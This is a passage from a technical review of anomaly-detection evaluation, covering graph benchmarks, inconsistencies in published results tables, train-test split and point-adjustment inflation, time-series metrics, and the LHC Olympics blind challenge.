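One could separate the two explanations for SmoothGNN's drop in AUROC by fitting it on the altered graph and leaving the relabelled nodes out of the score. If AUROC returned to about 0.80, that would show that these former anomalies caused the drop. The published tables do not include this calculation.

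### Which anomalies remain

On PubMed, AUROC depended far more on which anomalies were kept than on how many. The table gives AUROC for the eight detectors other than AHFAN, first with all 600 anomalies and then with the 19 that each strategy kept.

| Detector | All 600 | 19 core | 19 edge | 19 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCNAE | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| AnomalyDAE | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
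| MLPAE | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| CoLA | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGNN | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| HUGE-GAD | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| DOMINANT | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| GAD-NR | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

GCNAE's AUROC is 98.7% for the edge anomalies but 3.4% for the core ones. The latter is far worse than chance, since GCNAE gives a random normal paper a higher anomaly score than a random core anomaly about 97% of the time. Rarity cannot explain the difference, because the anomaly ratio is 0.1% in both cases.

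The gap is much too large to be chance, even with only 19 anomalies, and it reappears at a ratio of 0.5%, with 98 anomalies. At that ratio, GCNAE's AUROC is 16.4% for core anomalies and 99.4% for edge anomalies. GAD-NR again shows the opposite pattern, with 94% for core anomalies and 61% for edge anomalies.

AUROC is the average, over all anomalies, of the share of normal items that each anomaly outscores. GCNAE's 0.74 on the full graph could therefore be an average of many anomalies near 0.99 and a smaller number near zero. Random retention keeps roughly the same mixture and gives nearly the same AUROC, while core and edge retention separate the two groups.

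A likely explanation is that the two strategies keep different kinds of anomaly. Some PubMed anomalies have odd links and others have odd attributes, meaning their subject matter. *NeiGAD* (Qing, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that DOMINANT measures both link errors and attribute errors, with a setting that controls the weight of each. A detector that mostly measures link errors would find a densely connected group of papers with ordinary subject matter, while one that mostly measures attribute errors would miss it.

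DOMINANT and GAD-NR may do better on the core anomalies, and GCNAE on the edge ones, because the core anomalies are mostly unusual in their links and the edge ones in their subject matter. AnomalyDAE also reconstructs links, but its results are so close to GCNAE's that attribute errors probably dominate its score. This explanation fits MLPAE less well, since it doesn't use links yet reaches 0.85 on the core anomalies. Either those anomalies also have unusual attributes, or the averaged attributes of the former anomalies made the rest of the graph look more ordinary by comparison.

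The core anomalies might also lie close together and mask one another, as the strategy's name suggests. The experiment cannot settle this, because core and edge retention keep different nodes. Isolating the effect of arrangement would require comparing the same kind of anomaly in two arrangements.

On Twitter, results also depended on which anomalies were kept. HUGE-GAD's AUROC was 0.44 for core anomalies and 0.80 for edge ones, while SmoothGNN's was 0.78 and 0.61. Core anomalies are not consistently harder or easier to detect than edge ones, but a detector's result at a low anomaly ratio depends heavily on which anomalies remain, and a single random sample can hide this.

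### AHFAN and labels

Two detectors seem to avoid the collapse. AHFAN had a recall of 100% on Twitter at a ratio of 0.1%, with both core and edge retention. Its AUROC on the original graph was 100%, compared with 91% for the next best detector.

Zhou and colleagues group AHFAN with the unsupervised methods that work by reconstruction. Qing and colleagues describe it as a mix of spectral filtering and attention, which doesn't establish whether it learns from labels.

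The recall figures suggest that it does. With random retention on Twitter, AHFAN's recall at 0.1% was 45.83%. No whole number of hits out of 47 gives that percentage, but 11 out of 24 does, so about half of the anomalies are apparently missing from the count.

The PubMed tests with missing attributes provide stronger evidence. The graph has 600 anomalies, so recalls should be multiples of 1/600, and the other detectors' recalls are. AHFAN's 15 recalls in those tests are all multiples of 1/227. Only about one in 44 percentages with two decimals is a multiple of 1/227, so this cannot be a coincidence. Zhou and colleagues must have measured AHFAN on a held-out part of the graph containing 227 of the anomalies. Unsupervised detectors don't need a held-out part, but supervised ones do because they train on the labels of the remaining nodes.

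AHFAN's results therefore probably reflect how well it learns from a small number of known anomalies. With random retention on Twitter, it would have had about 23 labelled anomalies for training and choosing settings, and it missed more than half of the others. At 0.5%, with over a hundred labelled anomalies, it found 99% of the held-out anomalies. On PubMed at 0.1%, it had about a dozen labelled anomalies and found none of the others in two of the three versions. This resembles the factory simulation by Wheat and colleagues, in which the number of known faults mattered more than their share of the data.

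The perfect score on the full Twitter graph is suspicious even for a supervised method. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, and labels for it usually contain errors that no detector could predict. One of the 780 attributes may reveal the label.

### HUGE-GAD and the length of the list

HUGE-GAD appears to need no labels. On PubMed at a 0.1% anomaly rate, it found 18 of the 19 core anomalies, a recall of 94.7%, but its average precision was 3.3%.

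These figures are incompatible with a list of 19 papers, because average precision would be at least 81% if 18 of the 19 highest-scoring papers were anomalies. If the list had L papers, precision was at least 1/L at the first anomaly, at least 2/L at the second, and so on up to 18/L. Adding these and dividing by the 19 anomalies gives an average precision of at least 9/L. For that to be no more than 3.3%, L must be at least about 270, which is about 14 times the number of anomalies.

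Other detectors had shorter lists. With edge retention on the same graph, HUGE-GAD found 14 of 19 anomalies with an average precision of 3.05%, which requires a list of at least 180 papers. GCNAE found none, with an average precision of 7.9%. Its list was the top of its ranking and contained no anomalies, so that average precision is possible only if the list had no more than about 113 papers. By average precision, GCNAE ranked the anomalies better than HUGE-GAD, but its reported recall is zero and HUGE-GAD's is 74%.

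The rule seems to have changed even between tests of HUGE-GAD. On the full PubMed graph, it had an AUROC of 0.947, an average precision of 55% and a recall of 77%. In another test, Zhou and colleagues removed 10% of the attribute data and filled the gaps from neighbouring nodes. A shorter list of flagged nodes would explain why recall fell to 57% in that test even though AUROC and average precision rose slightly, to 0.954 and 59%.

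So the recall column cannot be used to compare detectors, or to show that rarity does not affect HUGE-GAD. With a list of 19 papers, HUGE-GAD might have found one or two of the core anomalies, or none. It did rank anomalies well on PubMed, where its AUROC was at least 0.94 whichever anomalies remained. It did not do as well on Twitter or Credit, and on Credit its AUROC was about 0.5 at every ratio.

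Even the average precision of 3.3% has two possible explanations. Lowering the anomaly ratio from 3.04% to 0.1% should by itself reduce HUGE-GAD's average precision from 55% to about 3.8%. Alternatively, HUGE-GAD may still give all 581 former anomalies high scores because they kept their links. The 19 real anomalies would then be spread among 600 high-scoring papers, for a precision of 3.2%. About 540 normal papers ranked above an average core anomaly, and former anomalies could account for most of them. If so, many of the supposed false alarms are papers that the original benchmark labeled as anomalies.

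### Errors in the tables

The May 2026 version of the benchmark has the wrong results for Credit with core retention. The rows repeat Twitter's figures exactly, including an out-of-memory entry for AnomalyDAE, although AnomalyDAE ran on Credit with the other two strategies. There are therefore no usable results for core anomalies on Credit, so they can't be compared with edge anomalies there.

Some of the other Credit figures are impossible as printed. AUROC and average precision both come from the ranks of the anomalies, so one limits the other. With k normal items for every anomaly, average precision cannot be lower than about

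4 / (9 × (k × (1 − AUROC) + ½))

With edge retention at 0.1%, k is 999 and DOMINANT's reported AUROC is 0.817. That AUROC implies an average precision of at least 0.24%, but the table lists 0.08%, slightly worse than random scores would get. GCNAE's AUROC of 0.892 implies an average precision of at least 0.41%, but the table lists 0.15%. For each detector, either the AUROC or the average precision is wrong, or the two come from different runs.

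DOMINANT's result on the original Credit graph also fails the check. An AUROC of 0.643 requires an average precision of at least 25%, but the reported value is 19%. When Zhou and colleagues removed 10% of the attribute data, AUROC dropped to 0.43 but average precision hardly changed. An AUROC of 0.43 is consistent with an average precision of 19%, so the original 0.643 is probably the mistake.

Several Twitter rows break the limit by smaller margins. With core retention, GCNAE's AUROC of 0.937 requires an average precision of at least 0.69%, but the reported value is 0.66%. An AUROC of 0.934 would remove the conflict, and that difference is too small to affect the argument. CoLA's AUROC of 0.62 on the original graph is less reliable because its average precision is below chance.

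These errors weaken any conclusion that depends on AUROC changing by a few points. They have less effect on the comparison between expected and reported average precision, which does not use AUROC. An error of a few points also could not explain the gap between 3.4% and 98.7% on PubMed.

Even with a consistent rule, the recall figures are also imprecise because so few anomalies remain. A detector that finds none of 19 anomalies could still have a true recall of 10% or more.

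### A graph with its own low ratio

Zhou and colleagues also ran the detectors on DGraph-Fin, a financial graph with 3.7 million accounts, without removing any anomalies. They intended this as a test of scale, and four of the nine detectors ran out of memory. The test also avoids the problems of relabelled nodes and averaged attributes.

The reported share of fraudulent accounts is 1.27%. The four unsupervised detectors that finished had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.54 and average precisions between 0.34% and 0.43%. Detectors that rank at about chance level should have an average precision close to the share of anomalies, so the share in the scored data was probably nearer 0.4%, possibly because the graph contains many accounts without a fraud label, which the evaluation counted as normal.

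Recall was 0.4% at best. On the altered Twitter graph, GCNAE ranked most anomalies above most normal users, so a longer list would have found them. On DGraph-Fin its AUROC was 0.54, so a longer list would find fraudulent accounts hardly faster than random selection. Improving detection there would require different attributes or a different kind of detector, because making fraud more common would not improve a nearly random ranking.

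## What audits of standard benchmarks found

DGraph-Fin has a naturally low anomaly ratio, which is unusual among the data sets researchers use to compare detectors. In most of them, anomalies are far more common than in practice, and some have faults that would make results misleading at any ratio.

### Anomaly ratios of common test sets

The table orders widely used test datasets from the highest anomaly ratio to the lowest. The ratios for Arrhythmia, Thyroid and KDD Cup are from *Anomaly Detection* (Fourure, Javaid and colleagues, 2021). The ratios for time series (readings in order over time) are from *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) and *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026).

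| Test data | Anomaly ratio | Compared with practice |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, factory photographs | 73% of images, 3.3% of pixels | mostly anomalies |
| VisA, factory photographs | 56% of images | roughly balanced |
| Credit, graph of card users | 22% | richer |
| KDD Cup, network connections | 19.7% | richer |
| Arrhythmia, heart patients | 14.6% | richer |
| Twitter, graph of users | 6.66% | richer |
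| ADBench, 57 tables | median 5% | mostly richer |
| TSB-AD, time series | 4.5% (one variable), 5.0% (several) | richer |
| SMD, SMAP, MSL, NAB and PSM, time series | medians from 2.1% to 10.0% | richer |
| PubMed, graph of papers | 3.04% | richer |
| Thyroid, patients | 2.5% | plausible for a clinic |
| DGraph-Fin, graph of accounts | 1.27% | realistic |
| UCR Anomaly Archive, time series | median 0.34% | realistic |
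| Credit-card fraud, payments | 0.17% | realistic |
| Enron, graph of e-mail users | 0.04% | realistic |

VisA has 9,621 normal photographs and 1,200 defective ones, but the usual split keeps about nine-tenths of the normal ones for training, so the test set has a much higher share of defects than the full data set. Han and colleagues excluded data sets with 40% anomalies or more from ADBench, so none of its data sets is balanced. In the ten image and text sets they added, they discarded anomalies until anomalies made up 5% of the data, so that rate does not reflect how common such anomalies are.

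In the KDD Cup dataset, attacks outnumber ordinary connections by about four to one, so researchers usually treat the ordinary connections as the anomalies. A detector fitted on the "normal" data therefore learns what attacks look like and scores well by flagging ordinary connections. Making the ordinary connections rarer would not make the benchmark a test of intrusion detection.

Even the realistic ratios are well above the one in 100,000 that Emmott and colleagues give for many security applications, and datasets with low ratios have other problems. Enron has only five outliers. Each UCR series has one labelled anomaly, and Liu and Paparrizos object that other unusual stretches are unlabelled, so a detector is penalized for flagging them. The credit-card data are more useful because their 492 frauds are enough to measure recall to within about four percentage points. However, the square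 rule implies that even 284,807 payments are slightly too few for a standard test to show that fraud exists.

In time series, the anomaly ratio also counts readings, not events. The median UCR series has about 30,000 readings and the median anomaly lasts 101 of them, a ratio of 0.34%, but those 30,000 readings contain only one event. The single-variable series that TSB-AD uses for evaluation average 47 events in about 52,000 readings, or one every 1,100 readings.

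Sensible curation made anomalies even more common in TSB-AD. Liu and Paparrizos collected 870 single-variable series with an average anomaly ratio of 2.4%. To keep large sources such as UCR and Yahoo from dominating the results, they used 350 series for evaluation and 48 for tuning. The evaluation series average 4.5% anomalies and the tuning series 3.5%, so the 472 left out average only about 0.7%.

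### How a train-test split raises F1

Fourure and colleagues measured how much an experimenter can raise F1 without improving the detector. They trained a one-class support vector machine with default settings on normal items only, and changed the test in four steps, averaging 100 runs per step.

1. Set aside 20% of all items for testing, so that the test ratio matches the ratio in the whole data set. Use the anomalies in the other 80% to set the threshold, then throw them away.
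2. Put those leftover anomalies into the test set instead. It now contains every anomaly but only a fifth of the normal items.
3. Set aside only 5% of the items, and again add the leftover anomalies. The test set still contains every anomaly, but only a twentieth of the normal items.
4. Choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test set itself.

The table gives F1, with the approximate test ratio that each step produces in brackets.

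| Step | Thyroid | Arrhythmia | KDD Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 (2.5%) | 0.45 (15%) | 0.10 (20%) |
| 2 | 0.65 (11%) | 0.72 (46%) | 0.76 (55%) |
| 3 | 0.78 (34%) | 0.87 (77%) | 0.94 (83%) |
| 4 | 0.80 (34%) | 0.89 (77%) | 0.97 (83%) |

AUROC, which does not depend on the ratio of anomalies to normal items, changed by at most 0.01 on each of the three data sets. The detector therefore ranked items no better, even though step 3 gave it more normal items to train on.

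Fewer normal items mean fewer false alarms, which raises precision. In steps 2 and 3 the detector flags as many items as there are anomalies, so recall rises too. The two-curve detector from the theory section, whose AUROC is 0.92, would have an F1 of 0.43, 0.63 and 0.78 at Thyroid's three ratios. The measured values are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.78, so the change in ratio accounts for nearly all of the rise.

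A trivial program could match some of the high scores. When 77% of items are anomalies, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.87, the same score the support vector machine got on Arrhythmia in step 3. On KDD Cup, average precision rose from 0.30 in step 1 to 0.87 in step 3, but the level expected by chance also rose, from 0.20 to 0.83. KDD Cup also looks like the hardest of the three data sets in step 1 and the easiest in step 2.

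Fourure and colleagues found that, on the same data sets, some published papers moved anomalies from the training split into the test set and others did not. Some papers compared their results with figures obtained under a different split, and many did not fully describe the split or the threshold. Identical precision, recall and F1 in a results table are a clue to the threshold, because the three match when it flags exactly as many items as there are anomalies.

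This inflation can be larger when anomalies are rare. Step 3 multiplies the ratio by about 14 on Thyroid but only by about four on KDD Cup, where the ratio was already high.

They advise recycling the anomalies but reporting only AUROC. Recycling makes the estimate steadier. On Thyroid, the standard deviation of AUROC between runs fell from 0.027 to 0.005. This approach works for comparing detectors across papers, but a user who cares about false alarms would still need precision at a stated reference ratio, as Siblini and colleagues calculate it.

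### A quantile rule that kept up with neural networks

A benchmark may not distinguish a good detector from a crude one, even when researchers agree on the split and the metric. Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues (2025) made this point in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* with a detector that takes only a few lines of code. It finds the 5th and 95th percentiles of each feature in the training data. An item's anomaly score is the share of its features that fall outside those limits, so a patient with extreme values on three of 20 measurements scores 0.15.

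They fitted this rule, which they call Quantiles, on the normal items in ADBench's data sets and ranked it by AUROC against four other detectors. DTE, which is based on diffusion models, had the best average rank. Quantiles came second, slightly ahead of the one-class support vector machine, DeepSVDD and GOAD. DeepSVDD is a neural network that learns to map normal items close to a single point, and GOAD is a neural network that learns to recognise the transformation applied to an item. None of the differences between Quantiles and the others was statistically significant.

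A detector that uses quantiles feature by feature cannot find an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because such a point has an ordinary value on every feature. ECOD failed on a similar case in simulations by Grosso and colleagues. So either ADBench contains few such anomalies, or averaging scores across data sets hides the failures. Röchner and colleagues stress that a new detector could be clearly better on one group of data sets, such as those with local anomalies, and the improvement could still disappear in an average over 57 unrelated data sets. Han and colleagues had already found that no unsupervised detector in ADBench was statistically better than the rest overall, although the detectors differed clearly on artificial anomalies of a known type.

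The result doesn't show that the five detectors are equally good, since a test can miss real differences. It's also possible that most anomalies in these tables are extreme on single features, an explanation that deserves more weight than Röchner and colleagues give it. In that case, the simple rule deserves its rank, and the benchmark is too easy because it mostly contains this kind of anomaly. Scores for each data set would help to separate the two explanations. Neither involves rarity, because the comparison used AUROC.

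Röchner and colleagues propose testing detectors by scenario. A scenario describes what a group of applications have in common, including the type of anomaly, the type of data, the time available and the aim. It can also specify the anomaly ratio. In one example, a hospital checks its records for errors overnight. Errors with the same cause form clusters, and staff would rather find ten errors with ten different causes than a hundred with one, so the test should reward variety in the errors found. In another, a bank scores payments within milliseconds to seconds, fraudsters keep changing their methods, and false alarms are expensive. Röchner and colleagues think that a few dozen scenarios at most would cover most applications.

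They also consider the objections that separate scenarios could split the field into niches that nobody can compare, and that having more aims to choose from makes it easier for researchers to find one on which their own method wins. They answer that current comparisons are broad but shallow, that the scenario should fix the aim before anyone picks an algorithm, and that papers can still report the usual scores.

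That answer depends on someone other than the algorithm's designers choosing the scenario, so the proposed workshops with experts from each application are important. Either way, there is a strong case for splitting results by type of anomaly, because GCNAE had opposite results on PubMed's core and edge anomalies.

### Held-out classes that look normal

Many image benchmarks are made from classification data, with labels such as "dog" or "truck". The experimenter treats nine of ten classes as normal and the tenth as the anomaly, then repeats the test with each class in turn. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, did this with Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They ran nearest-neighbour distance, Isolation Forest and LOF on the raw pixels, then on codes from an autoencoder trained on the normal images.

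The second column of the results gives leakage, the paper's term for the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. The other two columns give the share of held-out classes with an AUROC below 0.5 and the share with an AUROC within 0.05 of 0.5, both averaged over the three detectors.

| Data and features | Leakage | AUROC below 0.5 | AUROC near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
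| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 24% | 3% | 7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, codes | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 76% | 43% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, codes | 79% | 50% | 3% |
| Imagenette, pixels | 78% | 43% | 43% |
| Imagenette, codes | 84% | 50% | 33% |

On CIFAR-10's codes, the detectors rated half of the held-out classes as more normal than the normal images. This can happen when the held-out class lies in the middle of the wide region of feature space covered by the other nine varied classes. Its images then have many close neighbours, while an unusual image from one of the nine has few. Leakage would be 90% if ten equally common classes were completely mixed, and the two photograph collections are not far from that level.

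Reversing the score would correct it for the inverted classes but invert it for the others. Users don't know in advance which kind of anomaly will appear, so they can't know whether a high or a low score indicates one. A detector may average better on such a test only because it suits the overlaps in that data set, which is why Ascárate and colleagues want leakage reported alongside AUROC.

Leakage plausibly predicts inversion, but the evidence is limited. The six rows fall into two groups, one low and one high, and within Fashion-MNIST the codes have slightly less leakage than the pixels but about seven times as many inversions. The overlap also depends as much on the features as on the images. Pixels represent the content of a photograph poorly, and features from a large pretrained network, like those that raised AUROC in *FlexUOD*, might separate the same classes well.

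Inversion misleads at any anomaly ratio, because AUROC does not depend on that ratio. ADBench's image sets use the opposite arrangement, in which one class is normal and anomalies come from all the others. This probably causes less inversion, because a single normal class covers a smaller region. Liu and Paparrizos reject relabelled classification data for time series because, they argue, unsupervised detectors are not meant to find whichever class is smallest.

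### Point adjustment in time series

A fault in a machine or server can last for hundreds of readings. Point adjustment, a scoring rule from 2018, gives a detector credit for a whole anomalous segment if it flags any one reading in it. The reasoning, as *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains it, is that a single alert during a fault may be enough for someone to react in time. In the paper's worked example, adjustment raises a detector's precision from 0.75 to 0.92, its recall from 0.2 to 0.79 and its F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

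Random flags benefit even more. If a program flags a share q of all readings at random, the chance that it hits a segment of length L at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^L

The table shows how this affects a program that flags 1% of readings at random. The first column uses the average segment length in TSB-AD's multivariate evaluation series, and the second uses the UCR archive's medians.

| | 591 readings per segment, ratio 5% | 101 readings per segment, ratio 0.34% |
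|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting a segment | 99.7% | 64% |
| F1 without adjustment | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| F1 with adjustment | 0.91 | 0.28 |

Point adjustment credits a detector with every reading in an anomalous segment if it flags at least one of them. This inflates scores whether anomalies are rare or common, but most when they are long and frequent, as in most of the older benchmarks. A detector is more likely to flag a reading in a long segment by chance, and when anomalies are common, the credited readings far outnumber the false alarms.

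*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) demonstrated the problem in theory and in experiments, where random scores matched the best published methods. The rule also hides differences between real detectors. In an example from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), an anomaly lasts seven readings, and adjusted recall is 100% whether a detector flags the first three or a later three, though an engineer would much prefer the earlier alert.

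### What replaced it

TSB-AD changed both the data and the scoring. Liu and Paparrizos started with dozens of public collections and removed series that had inconsistent labels, implausibly many anomalies, or anomalies bunched at the end, which let a program score well by always flagging the last readings. The inconsistent labels and the bunching would make scores misleading whatever the proportion of anomalies.

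Their selection is also biased. To create more single-variable series, they split recordings with several variables into separate series and kept those on which at least one existing detector scored in the top 40%. This removes variables that show no sign of the fault, but also anomalies that all existing detectors miss.

To choose a metric, they tested ten on the same made-up detections. One set of random scores had a point-adjusted F1 of 0.73, compared with an ordinary F1 of 0.12. On the real series, random scores ranked 26th under point adjustment in a comparison with 32 real detectors, ahead of several of them. They chose VUS-PR, a form of the area under the precision-recall curve. It surrounds each labelled anomaly with a buffer in which near misses earn partial credit and averages the area over different buffer widths, so a detector that raises the alarm a few readings late is penalized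 only slightly.

Lyu tested whether detectors with no skill could score well on the replacement metrics. These detectors output independent noise, random walks, single spikes or regular spikes. On each of the 250 UCR series, they succeeded if they reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors. The table gives the share of series on which they succeeded, with one attempt and with the best of 41. Affiliation-F1, in the first row, rewards predictions that are close in time to an anomaly.

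| Metric | One attempt | Best of 41 | Median score of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11% | 98% | 0.68 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 60% | 0.60 |
| AUROC | 4% | 60% | 0.50 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 8% | 0.009 |

When only a single run is made and reported, the new metrics are all hard to inflate. Reporting only the best of many runs, which Lyu considers common in machine learning, inflates all of them except the metrics based on precision and a stricter form of point adjustment. This is partly because anomalies are rare. When a series has only one anomaly, luck can change AUROC a lot but barely changes the area under the precision-recall curve. On NAB, where anomalies are more common, enough attempts inflated even a precision-based metric.

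The inflated AUROCs must come mainly from random walks, which drift slowly and sometimes stay high for the whole anomaly. Independent noise can't explain them, because its AUROC over an anomaly of 101 readings would rarely fall outside 0.44 to 0.56. Real detectors, like random walks, tend to produce smooth scores, so a good AUROC on one event is weak evidence that the detector works, even when the event contains a hundred readings.

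Simple methods did much better on the new data and scoring than their reputation suggested. In 2024, a version of principal component analysis applied to short stretches of the series led TSB-AD's single-variable ranking, and more than half of the top 12 were statistical methods. Neural networks have since moved ahead. In *LEAP* (2026), a new neural detector had the best average VUS-PR of 24 methods on the 350 evaluation series. PaAno, another recent detector, scored 0.58 with extra post-processing, and TSPulse, a model pretrained on other time series, scored 0.54. The order still depends on the metric, since LEAP led on five of the nine metrics and PaAno led on the other four.

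The leading methods also differ in the data they were trained on. *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that several pretrained models on the leaderboard have been fine-tuned on the benchmark's 48 tuning series. Liu and Paparrizos add that the pretraining data of one of them, MOMENT, included anomaly-detection data sets. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), Zhong, Yu and colleagues trained a small supervised network on the labelled earlier part of five data sets. Its average score was 39% higher than that of unsupervised detectors fitted on clean data. This suggests that many later anomalies resemble earlier ones, which a new type of attack or fault would not.

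VUS-PR also reintroduces the dependence on the anomaly ratio that Fourure and colleagues warned about. LEAP averaged 0.459 on the UCR series, the best of any method there but well below the leading methods' scores on TSB-AD as a whole. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026), the best single-variable detector written by a language model scored 0.319 on TAB, another recent benchmark. UCR's anomalies may be harder to find, but they are also much rarer, which by itself lowers VUS-PR. The scores are therefore useful for comparing detectors on the same series, but not for judging which benchmark is harder.

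## Evidence from physics, computer security, fraud and factory inspection

Researchers in a few fields have tested detectors on data where anomalies were very rare to begin with, or where the organisers hid the number of anomalies from the analysts. The most careful of these tests comes from particle physics.

### The LHC Olympics

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider look for unknown particles among huge numbers of ordinary collisions. One strange collision is weak evidence of a new particle, because ordinary processes can usually produce something similar. Physicists therefore look for an excess, meaning more collisions of a certain kind than ordinary processes would produce. They aim to show that anomalies exist without having to identify each one.

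*The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) describes a blind test of such searches. The organisers simulated every collision, so they knew which ones involved a new particle. They gave entrants a labelled practice set of a million ordinary collisions and 100,000 that involved a new particle. They then released three unlabelled datasets, called "black boxes", and asked how likely it was that each contained nothing new, what the mass of any new particle was, and how many collisions involved it.

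Box 1 had a million collisions, of which 834 (0.083%) involved a new particle with a mass of 3.8 teraelectronvolts (TeV). The organisers chose 834 so that a simple count would show no significant excess. Box 2 had a million ordinary collisions and no anomalous ones. Box 3 had 3,200 anomalous collisions, about 0.3%, from a particle of 4.2 TeV that decayed in two ways. The organisers also changed the simulator's settings between boxes, so entrants could not assume that ordinary collisions would look exactly as they had in the practice set.

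Nine groups submitted blind answers for Box 1, and four got the particle's mass roughly right. One of those four had trained a network on the labelled practice collisions and later suspected that the network had not found the real signal. Only one entry, which estimated probability densities, also got the other properties right. A group that searched by hand reported a bump that came from an unusual simulator setting, not the new particle.

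The table shows the blind answers for the other two boxes.

| Method | Box 2 (no new particle) | Box 3 (new particle at 4.2 TeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | particle at 4.8 TeV | particle with partly invisible decay products |
| Recurrent autoencoder | particle at 4.2 TeV | nothing |
| Clustering | particle at 4.6 TeV | particle at 3.1 TeV |
| QUAK, several autoencoders combined | particle at 5 TeV | particle at 5 to 5.5 TeV |
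| Topic model | nothing | particle at 5.4 to 6.4 TeV |

Four of the five groups reported a particle in the box that had none. All four put it at a high mass, where ordinary collisions are so few that a handful of extra ones can look like a bump. Searching many masses makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent mass ranges and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) examines it using the competition's practice data.

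Nobody found the particle in Box 3, although that box had almost four times as many anomalous collisions as Box 1, so rarity can't explain the difference in results. Box 1's particle decayed in the same way as the one in the practice set, but Box 3's did not. Box 3's particle also decayed in two ways, and an analyst had to combine both to get a significant excess.

Results reported after the answers are known deserve much less weight. Several more groups reported finding the particle in Box 1 after the organisers revealed the answers for that box, and two of them put it at 3.5 TeV, the mass in the practice set. The group with the recurrent autoencoder reported a particle at 4.2 TeV in its blind answer for Box 2, but later described its result as showing no significant excess.

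### What happens as the signal gets rarer

The practice data also let researchers vary the number of anomalies while keeping everything else the same. One team in the competition compared autoencoders with a method called classification without labels (CWoLa), which trains a classifier to tell collisions in a chosen mass range from those just outside it. If a new particle has a mass in that range, the classifier can learn what its collisions look like. Otherwise the two groups are alike, and there is no difference for the classifier to learn.

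The team ran both methods at eight signal levels, from 0.6% down to 0.12% of the number of ordinary collisions in the range. With the most signal, CWoLa's AUROC was above 0.90, close to the 0.98 of a classifier trained on true labels. As the signal got rarer, CWoLa's AUROC fell, while the autoencoders' stayed about the same. The two methods performed equally well at about 0.3%. Below that, CWoLa could no longer detect the particle, but the autoencoders still raised the significance of the excess by two or three standard deviations.

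CWoLa needs enough anomalies to learn from, whereas an autoencoder learns what ordinary collisions look like, and those were always plentiful. The autoencoders' training data included the anomalous collisions, so the results are also some of the best evidence on contamination below 1%, a range that most of the contamination experiments skipped. Absorption did not get worse as anomalies became rarer. However, each network was trained on only 50,000 collisions for a single epoch, which would have left it little time to memorise anomalies.

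Other entrants saw the same pattern. Tag N' Train uses one of the two jets (sprays of particles) in each collision to provisionally label the collision as anomalous or normal, then trains a classifier for the other jet on those labels. It beat an autoencoder when 1% of collisions were anomalous, but did significantly worse at 0.3% and 0.1%. It did better at low anomaly ratios when its designers also specified the range of masses to search. A topic model's AUROC was 0.88 at an anomaly ratio of 10% and 0.81 at 1%, and its designers said it got considerably worse below 0.1%.

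It is unclear whether newer methods have moved this limit. In *Explicit or Implicit?*, Bresó-Pla, Greif and colleagues (2026) added between 500 and 10,000 anomalous collisions to 100,000 ordinary ones within a range of masses. They compared a network with built-in physical symmetries and one pretrained on about 100 million jets. Both did substantially better than a network with neither advantage, and they did about equally well at every ratio of anomalous to ordinary collisions. But the lowest ratio tested was about 0.5%, and CWoLa still worked at that ratio in the 2020 comparison. The networks also had a perfect sample of ordinary collisions to compare against, which a real search would not have.

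Phantom signals also remain a problem. *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) set AI agents a task based on the competition, with a score that rewards sensitivity to the signal and penalises selections that create false bumps. Eight models scored between 0.203 and 0.911, three of them below a CWoLa baseline of 0.436. The best-scoring agent had checked its method on samples with a weak signal and on samples with none.

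### Axelsson's calculation

Computer security researchers have worried about false alarms for longer. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) described a hypothetical small office network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Anomalies therefore made up 0.002% of the records.

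He then applied Bayes' theorem, which gives the same result as the precision formula in the theory section. A detector that flags every intrusive record needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the same false-positive rate gives a precision of 58%. If the false-positive rate is one in 1,000, precision is about 2% at best. Axelsson thought a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms, even if there were few enough to check them all.

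Axelsson called his probabilities subjective. He calculated what a detector would have to achieve at that ratio, but he did not measure any detector. Researchers have recently returned to the question of whether real detectors achieve it.

### How labels change the result

Much of the recent work concerns provenance-based intrusion detectors. These turn a computer's logs into a graph of processes (running programs), files and network connections, learn what normal activity looks like, and flag nodes that don't fit. Researchers usually test them on data from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a team attacked computers that were also running simulated everyday work. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025), Bilot and colleagues re-implemented eight of these systems and judged them unfit for practical use, despite their nearly perfect published scores.

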